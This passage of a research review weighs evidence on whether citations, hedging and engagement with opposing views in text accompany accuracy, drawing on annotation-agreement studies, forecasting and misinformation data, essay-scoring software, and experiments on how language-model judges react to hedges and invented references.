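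The rankings are better evidence that Llama had learned something. Its Bradley-Terry scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with those from the crowd's choices, compared with 0.12 for always answering "A". Two other models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, had reported kappas between 0.33 and 0.40 but rank correlations close to zero or slightly negative. Ocampo and colleagues found that both answered "B" too often. The crowd chose "B" often enough to produce matches, but the two models' answers barely separated good arguments from bad.

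A correlation of 0.48 is hard to judge because the dataset has only one crowd worker for each pair. Nobody knows how often a second worker would have made the same choice, so the highest correlation a model could reach is also unknown.

Rankings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and from Llama correlated at about 0.82 with each other, but each correlated at less than 0.5 with the crowd's. Perhaps both models judged the arguments well and the individual crowd workers were careless, or perhaps the models had picked up the same preferences from similar training text. A developer who used Qwen to check Llama's ratings would be reassured in either case.

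Ocampo and colleagues describe the models' answers as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but they count only pairs that got three different answers in three runs. Mistral-22B, the least stable model, gave the same answer in all three runs on only 35% to 49% of pairs, depending on the prompt. Llama, when given examples, never changed its answer.

### Intellectual humility on Reddit

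The qualities in these studies are broad, and raters might agree more on specific behaviour. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied intellectual humility, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and its opposite, intellectual arrogance. Both are closely related to hedging and the treatment of opposing views, though a post can be humble without containing a hedge.

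They began with a codebook, a list of labels with definitions, that Guo and colleagues had written for discussions of religion. They reworded most of the labels for politics and added two, "polarizing or tribalistic language" and "overinflated expertise". They removed "unsupported claim" because they judged it too subjective for fast-moving political arguments and did not want to turn the exercise into fact-checking. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to score evidence in forum posts.

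Two undergraduates and a graduate student labelled 350 posts from eight American political forums on Reddit. They went through the first 50 together, then worked in rounds of at most 100 posts, with two people labelling each post independently. After every round they calculated kappa, discussed each disagreement and sometimes rewrote a definition. The process took at least 40 hours of work. The table gives the seven labels the team kept, how often each appeared in the final dataset, and the kappa in each round.

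| Label | Type | Posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | Humble | 54 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Seeks out new information | Humble | 18 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Engages respectfully with other perspectives | Humble | 11 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Recognises limits of own knowledge | Humble | 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Condescending attitude | Arrogant | 23 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
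| Polarizing or tribalistic language | Arrogant | 21 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Close-minded absolutism | Arrogant | 16 | 0.20 | about 0 | 0.22 |

D'Alonzo and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.63 across seven labels in the last round, which they describe as moderate agreement. The same labels averaged about 0.19 in the first round and 0.40 in the second. The 0.63 excludes five labels that appeared in fewer than 1% of posts, and including them would lower the average to 0.39. Excluding them is defensible because kappa is erratic for rare labels, but rarity also affects the labels that remain. Only eight posts in the final dataset recognise the limits of the writer's knowledge, so a round of 100 posts would contain about two, too few for that label's perfect kappa to be strong evidence of agreement.

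Three raters who spend 40 hours arguing over every disagreement will come to share an interpretation of the codebook, and some of it will never be written down. The 0.63 is therefore what trained colleagues can achieve. A stranger, or a language model given only the written definitions, might do worse.

After the last round, all three annotators reviewed every post again and agreed on final labels. A post counted as humble if it had more humble labels than arrogant ones. The annotators split posts that were equally humble and arrogant, which gave 359 posts, of which 75 were humble, 55 arrogant and 229 neutral.

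D'Alonzo and colleagues first tried to reproduce these labels with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that automatically scores comments for attributes such as toxicity, insult, curiosity and respect. Their statistical model, which predicted humility from those attributes, had an F1 of 0.53 for humble posts and only 0.23 for arrogant ones. The attributes mostly describe tone, and a polite writer can be completely closed to other views. The model's weighted F1, which averages the three classes by size, was higher, at 0.67, because the model did well on the many neutral posts. Guessing at random in proportion to class size scores 0.47.

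OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 did better. Given the definitions and asked to pick one of the three classes, it reached a weighted F1 of 0.74, with 0.66 for humble posts and 0.56 for arrogant ones. Its kappa with the people's final labels was 0.49. It labeled roughly 40% of both the humble and the arrogant posts neutral, partly because it was instructed to choose neutral when in doubt. It almost never confused humble with arrogant.

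That pattern of mistakes may be tolerable for upweighting. About three-quarters of the posts GPT-4.1 labeled humble were humble, compared with roughly one in five of all posts. A developer with billions of pages can miss many good ones and still have enough. The misses would matter more if the missed posts had something in common, for instance if their writers showed humility without using familiar phrases such as "I think".

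D'Alonzo and colleagues then used the classifier in an experiment with 355 people, who discussed politics with AI agents on an imitation of Reddit. Half of the participants received feedback and a suggested rewording they could post whenever GPT-4.1 classified their draft comment as neutral or arrogant. Their comments scored 0.25 higher on a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble). But the same classifier triggered the feedback and scored the comments, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the suggestions, so some of the gain could be wording that GPT-4.1 classifies as humble. The participants' own ratings of their humility did not change.

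### Finding a hedge and judging it

Richárd Farkas, Veronika Vincze and colleagues organised the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition in which teams wrote programs to detect uncertain language. In one part, programs had to identify which sentences in biomedical papers and Wikipedia articles expressed uncertainty. The best F1 was about 86% on the biomedical papers but only about 60% on Wikipedia. Scientists hedge with a fairly small stock of phrases, such as "these results suggest", whereas Wikipedia's vague passages use many different ones, such as "some people believe". In a harder part, programs had to mark exactly which words in a biomedical sentence the hedge applied to, and the best F1 was about 57%.

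These scores measure how well programs copied a set of human labels, not how far people agreed with each other. They do show that a list of hedge words isn't enough to identify hedging. "May" is a hedge in "the drug may cause drowsiness" but gives permission in "patients may eat before the test".

Deciding whether a hedge is warranted is almost certainly harder, because a rater has to weigh the writer's confidence against the evidence. None of these studies asked raters to do exactly this, but the Reddit labels give some indirect evidence, because the same people applied all of them to the same posts. Annotators agreed most on labels with grammatical cues. "Acknowledges personal beliefs" can apply to any first-person opinion expressed without contempt, and "seeks out new information" requires only a sincere question. D'Alonzo and colleagues had added these cues to the definitions to make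 labelling more objective.

Agreement was poor for "close-minded absolutism", which requires a rater to decide whether forceful language ignores other views. It was zero in the last round for "overinflated expertise", which means exaggerating what one knows to make sweeping claims, though that label was very rare. The experts' alpha of 0.27 for local sufficiency fits the same pattern, since raters must also compare a conclusion with its support.

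D'Alonzo and colleagues tied the humility label to first-person language, which made it easier to agree on but probably a weaker sign of humility. "I think a split in the party is inevitable" gets the label, though the writer may be certain of it and unwilling to listen. Of the 91 humility labels in the dataset, 54 were for acknowledging personal beliefs. A rubric for hedging could develop the same problem if its designers kept rewriting it until kappa was high.

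### Noise and shared bias

Low agreement is less damaging than it looks if raters make independent mistakes, because averaging cancels many of them out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of the gain. If the reliability of one rater is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we take the experts' overall alpha of 0.40 as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of ten has 0.87. A small model trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings should also average out random errors, because they have no pattern for it to learn.

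Averaging scores does not remove errors that raters share. In Lauscher and colleagues' study, the number of characters in a text correlated at 0.37 to 0.42 with its overall score, although every text was between 70 and 200 words long. Longer posts may contain more reasons and deserve higher scores, or linguists and crowd workers may both be impressed by length. Raters would agree just as much in either case, and a small model trained on these scores would learn to favour long pages. Running the same language model many times doesn't help either, because each run is likely to repeat the same errors.

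A model can also match people's labels by relying on the wrong features. When D'Alonzo and colleagues put example posts in the prompt, they noticed the model relying too heavily on particular features of the examples, so they removed the examples. Sometimes the human labels were at fault. One annotator had marked a post calling another user disgusting as a personal attack, but the team later dropped that label because it was rare, so the post counted as neutral. GPT-4.1 labelled it arrogant, a sensible answer that was scored as wrong.

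A better check is to measure agreement on texts where the easy clue and the reasoning suggest different scores. For hedging, these would include confident claims with strong evidence and no hedge words, and sweeping claims that begin with "I think" or end with "but who knows". A rater that only counts hedge words would score the sweeping claims above the well-supported ones, even if it had matched people well on an ordinary sample.

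## Observational studies: whether these signals accompany accuracy

Two raters can agree that a page is carefully argued even when it is wrong. To find out whether texts with the three signals are more often right, researchers have mostly collected existing texts, measured the signals and compared them with some record of accuracy. These studies are observational because the researchers don't alter the texts. Most use a substitute for accuracy, such as an expert's opinion that an article is credible, since checking every claim in a long article takes hours. Forecasts are easier to check because the event eventually happens or doesn't.

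### Forty articles

The Credibility Coalition, a project of researchers and journalists, tried to break the credibility of news down into specific features. In *A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018), six trained annotators answered questions about 16 signals in 40 widely shared articles on climate science and public health. Specialists in the two subjects rated how credible each article was.

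Eight indicators concerned the text itself, including clickbait titles, emotional tone, logical fallacies, citation of organisations and studies, and "calibration of confidence". The last name is misleading, since nobody can measure calibration from one article. *How Annotation Enables Machine Learning* (Judell, 2018) describes a later round of the project, in which annotators looked for places where authors "acknowledge uncertainty or the possibility that things might be otherwise", which an author could do even where no doubt was warranted.

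The team's slides list four indicators that correlated with the specialists' ratings: a clickbait title, an exaggerated or emotional tone, an outside fact-checker's verdict, and whether the article represented its sources accurately. The list does not include citing studies or calibration of confidence. An annotator has to open the sources to judge whether an article represents them accurately, so a scorer reading only the page can't apply the version of the evidence signal that correlated with the ratings.

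Forty articles are too few to conclude that citations don't matter. In a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between citing studies and credibility were 0.3, which would be quite useful, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. An observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.56. Testing 16 indicators also risks false positives. If none were related to credibility and each were tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

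Zhang and colleagues say in their slides that their goal was a structure, a process and data, not a score. They also found that annotators' credibility ratings moved closer to the specialists' after the annotators had answered the questions. That is mildly encouraging for rubrics, though the annotators may have improved only because the questions made them read each article more slowly.

### Credible according to whom

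Experts don't all mean the same thing by "credible." In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 49 journalism and media students, 26 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, three climate scientists and three journalists rate the same 50 popular articles on climate and the environment. With about 15 ratings per article from either the students or the freelancers, the correlation was 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists'.

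The experts' 147 written explanations suggest a reason. The scientists emphasised accuracy and the evidence in the article, while the journalists emphasised the publication's reputation. Most readers have some idea which newspapers are respected, but few can tell whether an article has described a climate model correctly.

This matters for validating a scorer, because a program that had learned only to recognise the house style of respected outlets might agree well with the journalists. The scientists' criteria are much closer to honest reasoning and harder to copy. But the comparison includes only three journalists and three scientists, and Bhuiyan and colleagues chose climate because scientists largely agree about it. Expert ratings would be a less reliable standard on a topic with less consensus.

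Crowd raters who had less education or were not Democrats disagreed more with the experts. The crowd agreed most with the experts on opinion pieces and on articles from left-leaning publications.

### True and false news

Some news datasets label each article as misinformation or not, which is a closer measure of accuracy than a credibility rating. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, used four such datasets, two on politics and two on celebrities, with about 19,000 articles in total. A version of Meta's Llama 2 answered 19 questions about each article, all worded so that "yes" counted against the article.

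All 19 faults were more common in misinformation, and 12 were significantly associated with it in every collection. Three of the six most strongly associated were a lack of cited studies or documents, of supporting evidence and of cited experts. This is the best evidence so far that cited evidence accompanies accuracy in ordinary news.

Hedging did worse as a sign of accuracy. The closest question was whether the article contains claims that explicitly lack confirmation, and such claims too were more common in misinformation in all four collections. A gossip writer who reports a secret wedding and adds that nobody has confirmed it is being open about the doubt, but articles like that are often wrong. A rubric that rewarded any admission of uncertainty could therefore rank them higher.

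Leite and colleagues then combined the 19 answers into a verdict without using the true labels, by estimating each signal's weight from the pattern of answers. The combined verdict had an average F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.57 when they asked Llama directly whether the article contained misinformation. A smaller model trained on the true labels scored 0.89 on test articles from the same collection as its training articles. On articles from the other collections it scored 0.46, while the combined verdict scored 0.75. So the signals seem to carry over between topics better than what the trained model learned.

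The errors are more worrying for upweighting. The method missed about a third of the misinformation, and Llama had marked only 2% of those missed articles as lacking cited documents. That 2% is low partly because the method passes articles with few marks against them. Still, a good deal of misinformation appeared well sourced in Llama's ratings, and a developer who upweights the best-sourced pages would include it.

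Llama may also have used its memory of the stories. One question asked whether other reputable outlets had reported the same thing, which nobody can answer from the article alone. If Llama recognised a famous hoax, that could have affected its answers about citations as well. The signals also overlapped heavily. Dropping the question about cited documents lowered F1 the most, but only by 1.1% on average.

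More recent work scores whole websites from their articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had Llama 3.3 judge each one for factuality, bias, propaganda and deceptive titles, without giving it the site's name. They weighted each article by

1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

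so a 2024 article on a site last updated in 2026 counts one third as much as a new one. A simple decision tree then predicted the factuality rating that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had given the site. Weighting by date raised its accuracy from 90% to 95%.

Eldifrawi and colleagues' system judged factuality by searching Google for evidence and comparing the article with what it found. This checks the claims rather than how the author argued for them, and the study did not measure citations or hedging. A developer could hardly run such a check on billions of pages. The outcome is also partly circular, because Media Bias/Fact Check itself rates sites mainly on factuality and bias. The study's more useful lesson is that many articles from one source are more informative than a single article.

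### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who states a probability can be scored when the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the stated probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

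Forecasters get the best Brier score on average, which is the lowest, by stating the confidence they actually have. If events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.8 will average 0.16, while one who always says 1 will average 0.20 and one who always says 0.5 will average 0.25. Unlike calibration, the score also improves when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 60% of events happen, a speaker who gives 60% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but averages 0.24, barely better than always saying 0.5.

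### Better forecasters hedge more, but their hedged forecasts are worse

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used these scores to study the language of good forecasters. Their first dataset contained 55,099 forecasts with explanations, written by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a website where people give probabilities for world events and can explain their reasoning. Because people choose their own questions and some choose easy ones, the team standardised each Brier score against everyone else's on the same question. They then compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst.

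The second dataset contained about 16,000 notes in which financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. An analyst's error was the gap between forecast and result, as a fraction of the result. Here the team standardised each error against the analyst's own average, to compare accurate and inaccurate forecasts by the same analysts.

| Feature of the text | Best 500 forecasters, compared with the worst 500 | Analysts' accurate notes, compared with their inaccurate ones |
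|---|---|---|
| Uncertain statements | More | Fewer |
| References to past events | More | More |
| Numbers | More | More |
| Nouns | More | More |
| Quoted outside text | More | Not measured |

The better forecasters on Good Judgment Open also wrote longer explanations (69 tokens on average, compared with 47) in more neutral language. Phrases such as "it is likely", "based on the" and "however" were associated with good forecasters, and "it will be" with bad ones. A program given only the text could tell the top 500 from the bottom 500 about 70% of the time. When a language model ranked new forecasters by their first explanation alone, 67 of its top 100 turned out to be in the better half, compared with 62 when they were ranked by the score of that first forecast.

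Hedging is the only feature in the table that changes direction. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty in general, but that any one person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Both can be true at once, as in this invented example of two analysts with two notes each:

| Note | Share of sentences that hedge | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, on a company she knows well | 30% | 5% |
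| Ana, on a company she finds puzzling | 50% | 11% |
| Ben, on a company he knows well | 10% | 12% |
| Ben, on a company he finds puzzling | 30% | 18% |

On average, Ana hedges twice as much as Ben (40% against 20%) and has about half the error (8% against 15%). But each of them is less accurate in the note where they hedge more. Across the four notes, the correlation between hedging and error is about −0.08, close to zero. A rater who sees only one note, with 30% of its sentences hedged, can't tell whether it is the most accurate of the four or the least accurate.

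Web pages pose the same problem, because a scorer usually has only one page by an unknown author. Upweighting heavily hedged pages would select careful writers, but it would also select the pages on which those writers were least sure. Ana differs from Ben in how her hedging compares with other people's on similar questions, and a scorer can detect that only with several documents by the same author or many on the same question. Otherwise, it can compare claims within one document to check whether the better-supported ones are stated more firmly.

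The evidence for this explanation is thin. To test it, Zong and colleagues checked whether analysts who hedged more had lower average errors. The correlation was −0.24, in the predicted direction, but with only 19 analysts the true figure could easily be zero. Hedging may also mean different things in the two datasets, since one contains amateurs writing about geopolitics and the other contains professionals writing about company earnings.

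Grieve and Woodfield studied Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented stories, and found that his false articles were less dense with information and less confident than his genuine ones, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024). This fits the idea that writers sound less sure when they have less evidence. The research covers only one reporter, who was trying to hide what he was doing, but the comparison holds the author constant, which few studies do.

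The features that didn't change direction are references to the past, numbers and nouns. These are crude measures, and some of the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But one would expect these features from writers who cite specific facts, so the forecasting data support cited evidence more than hedging as a sign of accuracy. Quotation is a weaker sign, since the team counted only text in quotation marks and did not check the sources. They did not measure how forecasters treated opposing views, and a preference for "however" is very weak evidence of this.

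### A well-argued mistake

In 2021, American inflation surprised nearly all professional forecasters. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) reports that consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93% that year. The Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, although its members updated their forecasts during the year. In January, the Blue Chip panel of economists expected 2.0%. The panel's ten highest forecasts averaged only 0.8 points above its ten lowest, so the highest ten averaged at most 2.8%.

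Stevanović attributes the failure to forecasters' models, which were trained mostly on data from decades of low, stable inflation. When he corrected a simple statistical model using its errors from 1978 and 1979, it forecast inflation of 6.83%. Members of the public who remembered the 1970s also did better. In February 2021, people over 60 expected inflation of 4.0%, while people under 40 expected 3.0%. He concludes that where a forecaster's starting assumptions came from mattered more than how sophisticated the model was.

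He did not analyse how the forecasts were written, but the episode is a useful test of the draft rubric. An economist writing in December 2020 could have cited thirty years of data, given a sensible range and answered people who worried about government spending. That report would have deserved high marks on all three signals despite being badly wrong. A pensioner who correctly remarked that prices were about to rise sharply would have scored close to zero.

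The 2021 case doesn't make hunches better than reports, because someone who expected a repeat of 1970s inflation in an ordinary year would have forecast far too high. But forecasters who share the same data make the same mistake, so a thousand careful reports on inflation in 2021 are closer to one observation than to a thousand. A study that counted them separately would greatly overstate the certainty of its result, whichever way it came out.

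### Topic, skill and imitation

Pages that cite sources may be accurate more often only because of their topics. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages of science and 100 of celebrity gossip, and 80 of the science pages and 10 of the gossip pages cite sources. Suppose also that 90% of science pages and 50% of gossip pages are accurate, whether or not they cite sources. Across both topics, 77 of the 90 pages that cite sources are accurate (86%), compared with 63 of the 110 that don't (57%), even though citing makes no difference within either topic. Comparing pages only within a topic, as the Olmo 3 recipe does when it ranks them, would remove this misleading correlation.

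Matching documents by topic would not remove differences between authors. One of the collections that Leite and colleagues used contains real political news by journalists and false versions of it by paid crowd workers. Both halves cover the same topics, but the crowd workers had no genuine documents to cite and little reason to invent any. Missing citations in that collection may therefore identify the kind of author, and a fluent liar with more time would not leave the same trace.

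A signal that only identifies good authors could still be useful to a developer. If skilled people cite more, upweighting pages with citations favors their pages, whatever their reason for citing. This works only as long as other writers don't start imitating them. According to the minutes of a meeting at W3C, which sets web standards, Sandro Hawke said that a good indicator needs agreement between raters as well as a correlation with credibility (W3C, 2018). He added that the studies so far had not covered security, by which he presumably meant how hard an indicator is to fake. Leite and colleagues also warn that people who spread misinformation could learn which signals matter and supply them.

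These signals have become easy to fake. A reference list used to suggest that the writer had done some reading, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. Synthetic documents are the extreme case, because a developer can give the rubric to the model that writes them. Every citation and hedge would then be there because the rubric rewards it, whereas the correlations in these studies come from writers who mostly had no rubric to aim for.

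## Controlled experiments: whether raters reward substance or academic style

Pages with citations may score higher because they contain better reasoning or because they sound academic. Collecting more pages won't distinguish these explanations, but an experimenter can by changing one property of a text and keeping the rest the same.

### The four-version test

In the simplest design, researchers write sound and unsound versions of one argument, each in both a plain and an academic style. The example and its average scores out of 5 are invented.

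| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | "After the council put speed humps on Mill Lane, crashes fell from 12 a year to 5. On four nearby streets without humps they stayed at about 12, so the humps probably helped." | 3.0 |
| Sound, academic | "Following the installation of speed humps, annual collisions on Mill Lane declined from 12 to 5. Frequencies on four nearby untreated streets remained at approximately 12, suggesting a beneficial effect." | 4.2 |
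| Unsound, plain | "After the council put speed humps on Mill Lane, crashes fell from 12 a year to 5. On four nearby streets without humps they fell just as much, so the humps probably helped." | 1.8 |
| Unsound, academic | "Following the installation of speed humps, annual collisions on Mill Lane declined from 12 to 5. Frequencies on four nearby untreated streets declined commensurately, suggesting a beneficial effect." | 3.4 |

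In the unsound versions, the writer credits the humps with the fall in crashes, even though crashes fell just as much on the streets without humps.

The effect of substance is the average gain from making the argument sound, and the effect of style is the average gain from making it academic:

- Substance: ½ × [(3.0 − 1.8) + (4.2 − 3.4)] = ½ × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.0
- Style: ½ × [(4.2 − 3.0) + (3.4 − 1.8)] = ½ × (1.2 + 1.6) = 1.4

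These raters notice bad reasoning, but they give more credit for academic style. The unsound academic version scores higher than the sound plain one, so a developer who kept everything above 3.2 would keep both academic versions and drop both plain ones. Academic wording also makes the flaw harder to see, since the score gap between the sound and unsound versions shrinks from 1.2 in plain wording to 0.8 in academic wording.

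The comparison between 1.0 and 1.4 depends on how bad the flaw is, since a worse flaw would have made the effect of substance larger. The order of the four scores is more informative because it determines which pages a developer would select.

The two versions also need to claim the same evidence. If the academic version had said "comparable streets" instead of "nearby streets", it would have claimed better evidence than the plain one, and a higher score might have been fair. A proper test would use many arguments and show each rater only one version of each, so that nobody could spot the difference by comparing them.

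The experiments below mostly test short answers to questions, not web pages. Few include all four versions, but together they cover most of the design.

### What sways human readers

A confident tone makes people less likely to notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to prompt the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each text, another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

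The crowd found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the assertive texts. The crowd thought the cautious texts contained more errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious texts had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

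Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that raters were rewarding tone, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The error counts are stronger evidence because the researchers' checks provide a standard of accuracy. They acknowledge that this standard is imperfect, since they did the checks themselves and knew what they were looking for.

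The cautious texts were also a poor imitation of honest hedging. The team told the models to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and one model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, said it knew little about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. The share of outright refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the team had to exclude them. So the experiment is good evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but weak evidence that readers punish proportionate doubt.

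Another result suggests that raters let a general impression affect specific judgements. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

Complex language had a different effect from confident language. Texts that sounded more complex got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.53), but the crowd did not report significantly more or fewer factual errors in them. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex texts. Academic style can therefore be some evidence of accuracy, and a scorer that ignored it entirely might lose a little useful information.

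Long words don't always impress readers. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, notes that most undergraduates admit to choosing more complex vocabulary to seem intelligent. In three experiments, he found that readers judged writers to be less intelligent when their texts were more complex, whether the original text was good or bad. However, he studied needless complexity, and his readers judged authors rather than facts. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to write like an expert could have added useful detail along with technical terms. "Academic style" covers both needless complexity and this kind of technical writing, so an experiment that finds an effect of style needs to specify which features it changed.

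Persuasion researchers studied the treatment of opposing views long before language models existed. Their experiments compare a message that gives only one side with a message that also mentions the other. Meta-analyses by the communication scholars Mike Allen (1991) and Daniel O'Keefe (1999) found that messages that raise an objection and refute it are, on average, slightly more persuasive than messages that ignore it. Messages that raise an objection and leave it unanswered tend to be less persuasive, although O'Keefe found that advertising is an exception.

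A writer who only wants to win has a reason to answer objections, so answering them is weak evidence of fair-mindedness. Raters who give a high score to a text that answers objections may also be responding to how convincing it is. An experiment could separate fairness from persuasiveness by replacing the strongest objection in a text with a weak one, while keeping the length and tone of the reply the same. A rater who cares about fairness should then lower the score.

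### Essay-scoring software and generated nonsense

Some raters reward style even when a text has no substance. In 2014 the writing researcher Les Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of pompous gibberish. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 of these essays to a practice website for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. The website scored them with e-rater, a program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Every essay got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. One of the 16 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

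E-rater estimates the score a human grader would give by measuring features such as essay length, the number and length of paragraphs, and the length and rarity of words. Human graders tend to give higher scores when these measures are higher, so the estimates are often good. Perelman compares this to guessing how well read people are from the bookshelves in their house, which stops working when people buy books by the foot. Of the 16 essays with top scores, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the website's limit of 1,000.

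*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes ETS's response, a program that flags such essays. According to Perelman, a long-standing critic of automated scoring, the paper's own data show that the updated e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the 20,000 nonsense essays in one of its test sets. He also argues that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could use the generator in an exam. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. ETS researchers have suggested that memorised passages may explain why e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did.

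A large language model would presumably identify the gravity sentence as nonsense. The small model that scores the full corpus is more like e-rater. It uses far richer features than word length, but it learns whatever features go with high ratings in its training sample. Scholarly phrasing and sound reasoning often occur together in ordinary web pages, so training on those pages does little to teach the model to tell them apart. Adding unsound academic pages and sound plain ones to the sample would provide examples that separate the two, but none of the studies here tried this.

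### Model raters and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether hedges change the verdicts of language models acting as judges. In its first part, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The team had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I'm not sure" to the answers without changing their content, and people checked the results.

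The test includes correct and incorrect answers, both plain and hedged, so the arithmetic of the four-version test applies. The first four columns of numbers give the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge marked as correct. The last two give the effects in percentage points, calculated as in the speed hump example.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, hedged | Effect of being correct | Effect of hedging |
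|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% | +38 | −44 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% | +68 | −5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% | +65 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% | +69 | −13 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% | +78 | +3 |

Hedging affected the verdicts of Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, more than correctness did, even though the judge was given the right answer. Most of the other judges marked hedged answers down by much less. GPT-4o was an exception among the strong models, rejecting about a quarter of the correct answers when they contained a hedge.

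These judges had a reference answer, which a rater of web pages doesn't have. In the test's second part, judges have no reference answer and must choose the correct one of two responses to an instruction. Llama-3-70B chose correctly 88.5% of the time when both responses were plain, but only 72.0% of the time when the correct one was hedged and the incorrect one wasn't.

The final comparison is the hardest, because one response, both or neither could be correct. Llama-3-70B preferred the responses of a stronger model, GPT-4o, to those of a weaker one, GPT-3.5-turbo, by 58.6% to 41.4%. When the team added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's by 77.2% to 22.8%.

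So hedges had little effect on Llama-3-70B's judgments when it could look up the answer, and a large effect when it couldn't easily tell which response was better. This pattern is tentative because it comes from one judge on different tasks. Still, hedges may also affect scores for web pages, since a rater there usually has no reference answer and no clearly wrong alternative.

Hedging seemed not to affect the human judges. Nine people, three for each version, judged 100 answers and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Tone clearly influenced the crowd in Hosking and colleagues' study, but that crowd had no reference answers, and these nine people did. People may well rely on tone only when they can't check the facts, as Llama-3-70B does.

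Some of the penalty for hedging could be reasonable under a different rubric. One EMBER response reads "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." The draft rubric would mark this down on confidence because it expresses false uncertainty about simple arithmetic. The judges were asked to decide whether answers were correct, so for them the penalty was an error. The test can't show how a judge would treat a hedge that the evidence justifies, because GPT-4o added the hedges without regard to how certain each answer was.

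### Invented references

Invented references can change verdicts too. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six judges to choose between pairs of answers. They then had a model invent a source, such as a book with an author and page number, for one of the answers, and asked again. The judges kept their original choice between 66% (ChatGPT) and 87% (Claude-3.5) of the time.

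Judges also switch their choice when the answers stay the same, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on unaltered answers as a baseline. The table shows how often each judge switched in each case, and the last column gives the difference.

| Judge | Switched with no change | Switched after an invented reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4% | 33.8% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 21.3% | 13.8 |
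| Qwen2-72B | 9.6% | 22.1% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 11.6% | 20.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 8.5% | 13.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.4% | 15.4% | 1.0 |

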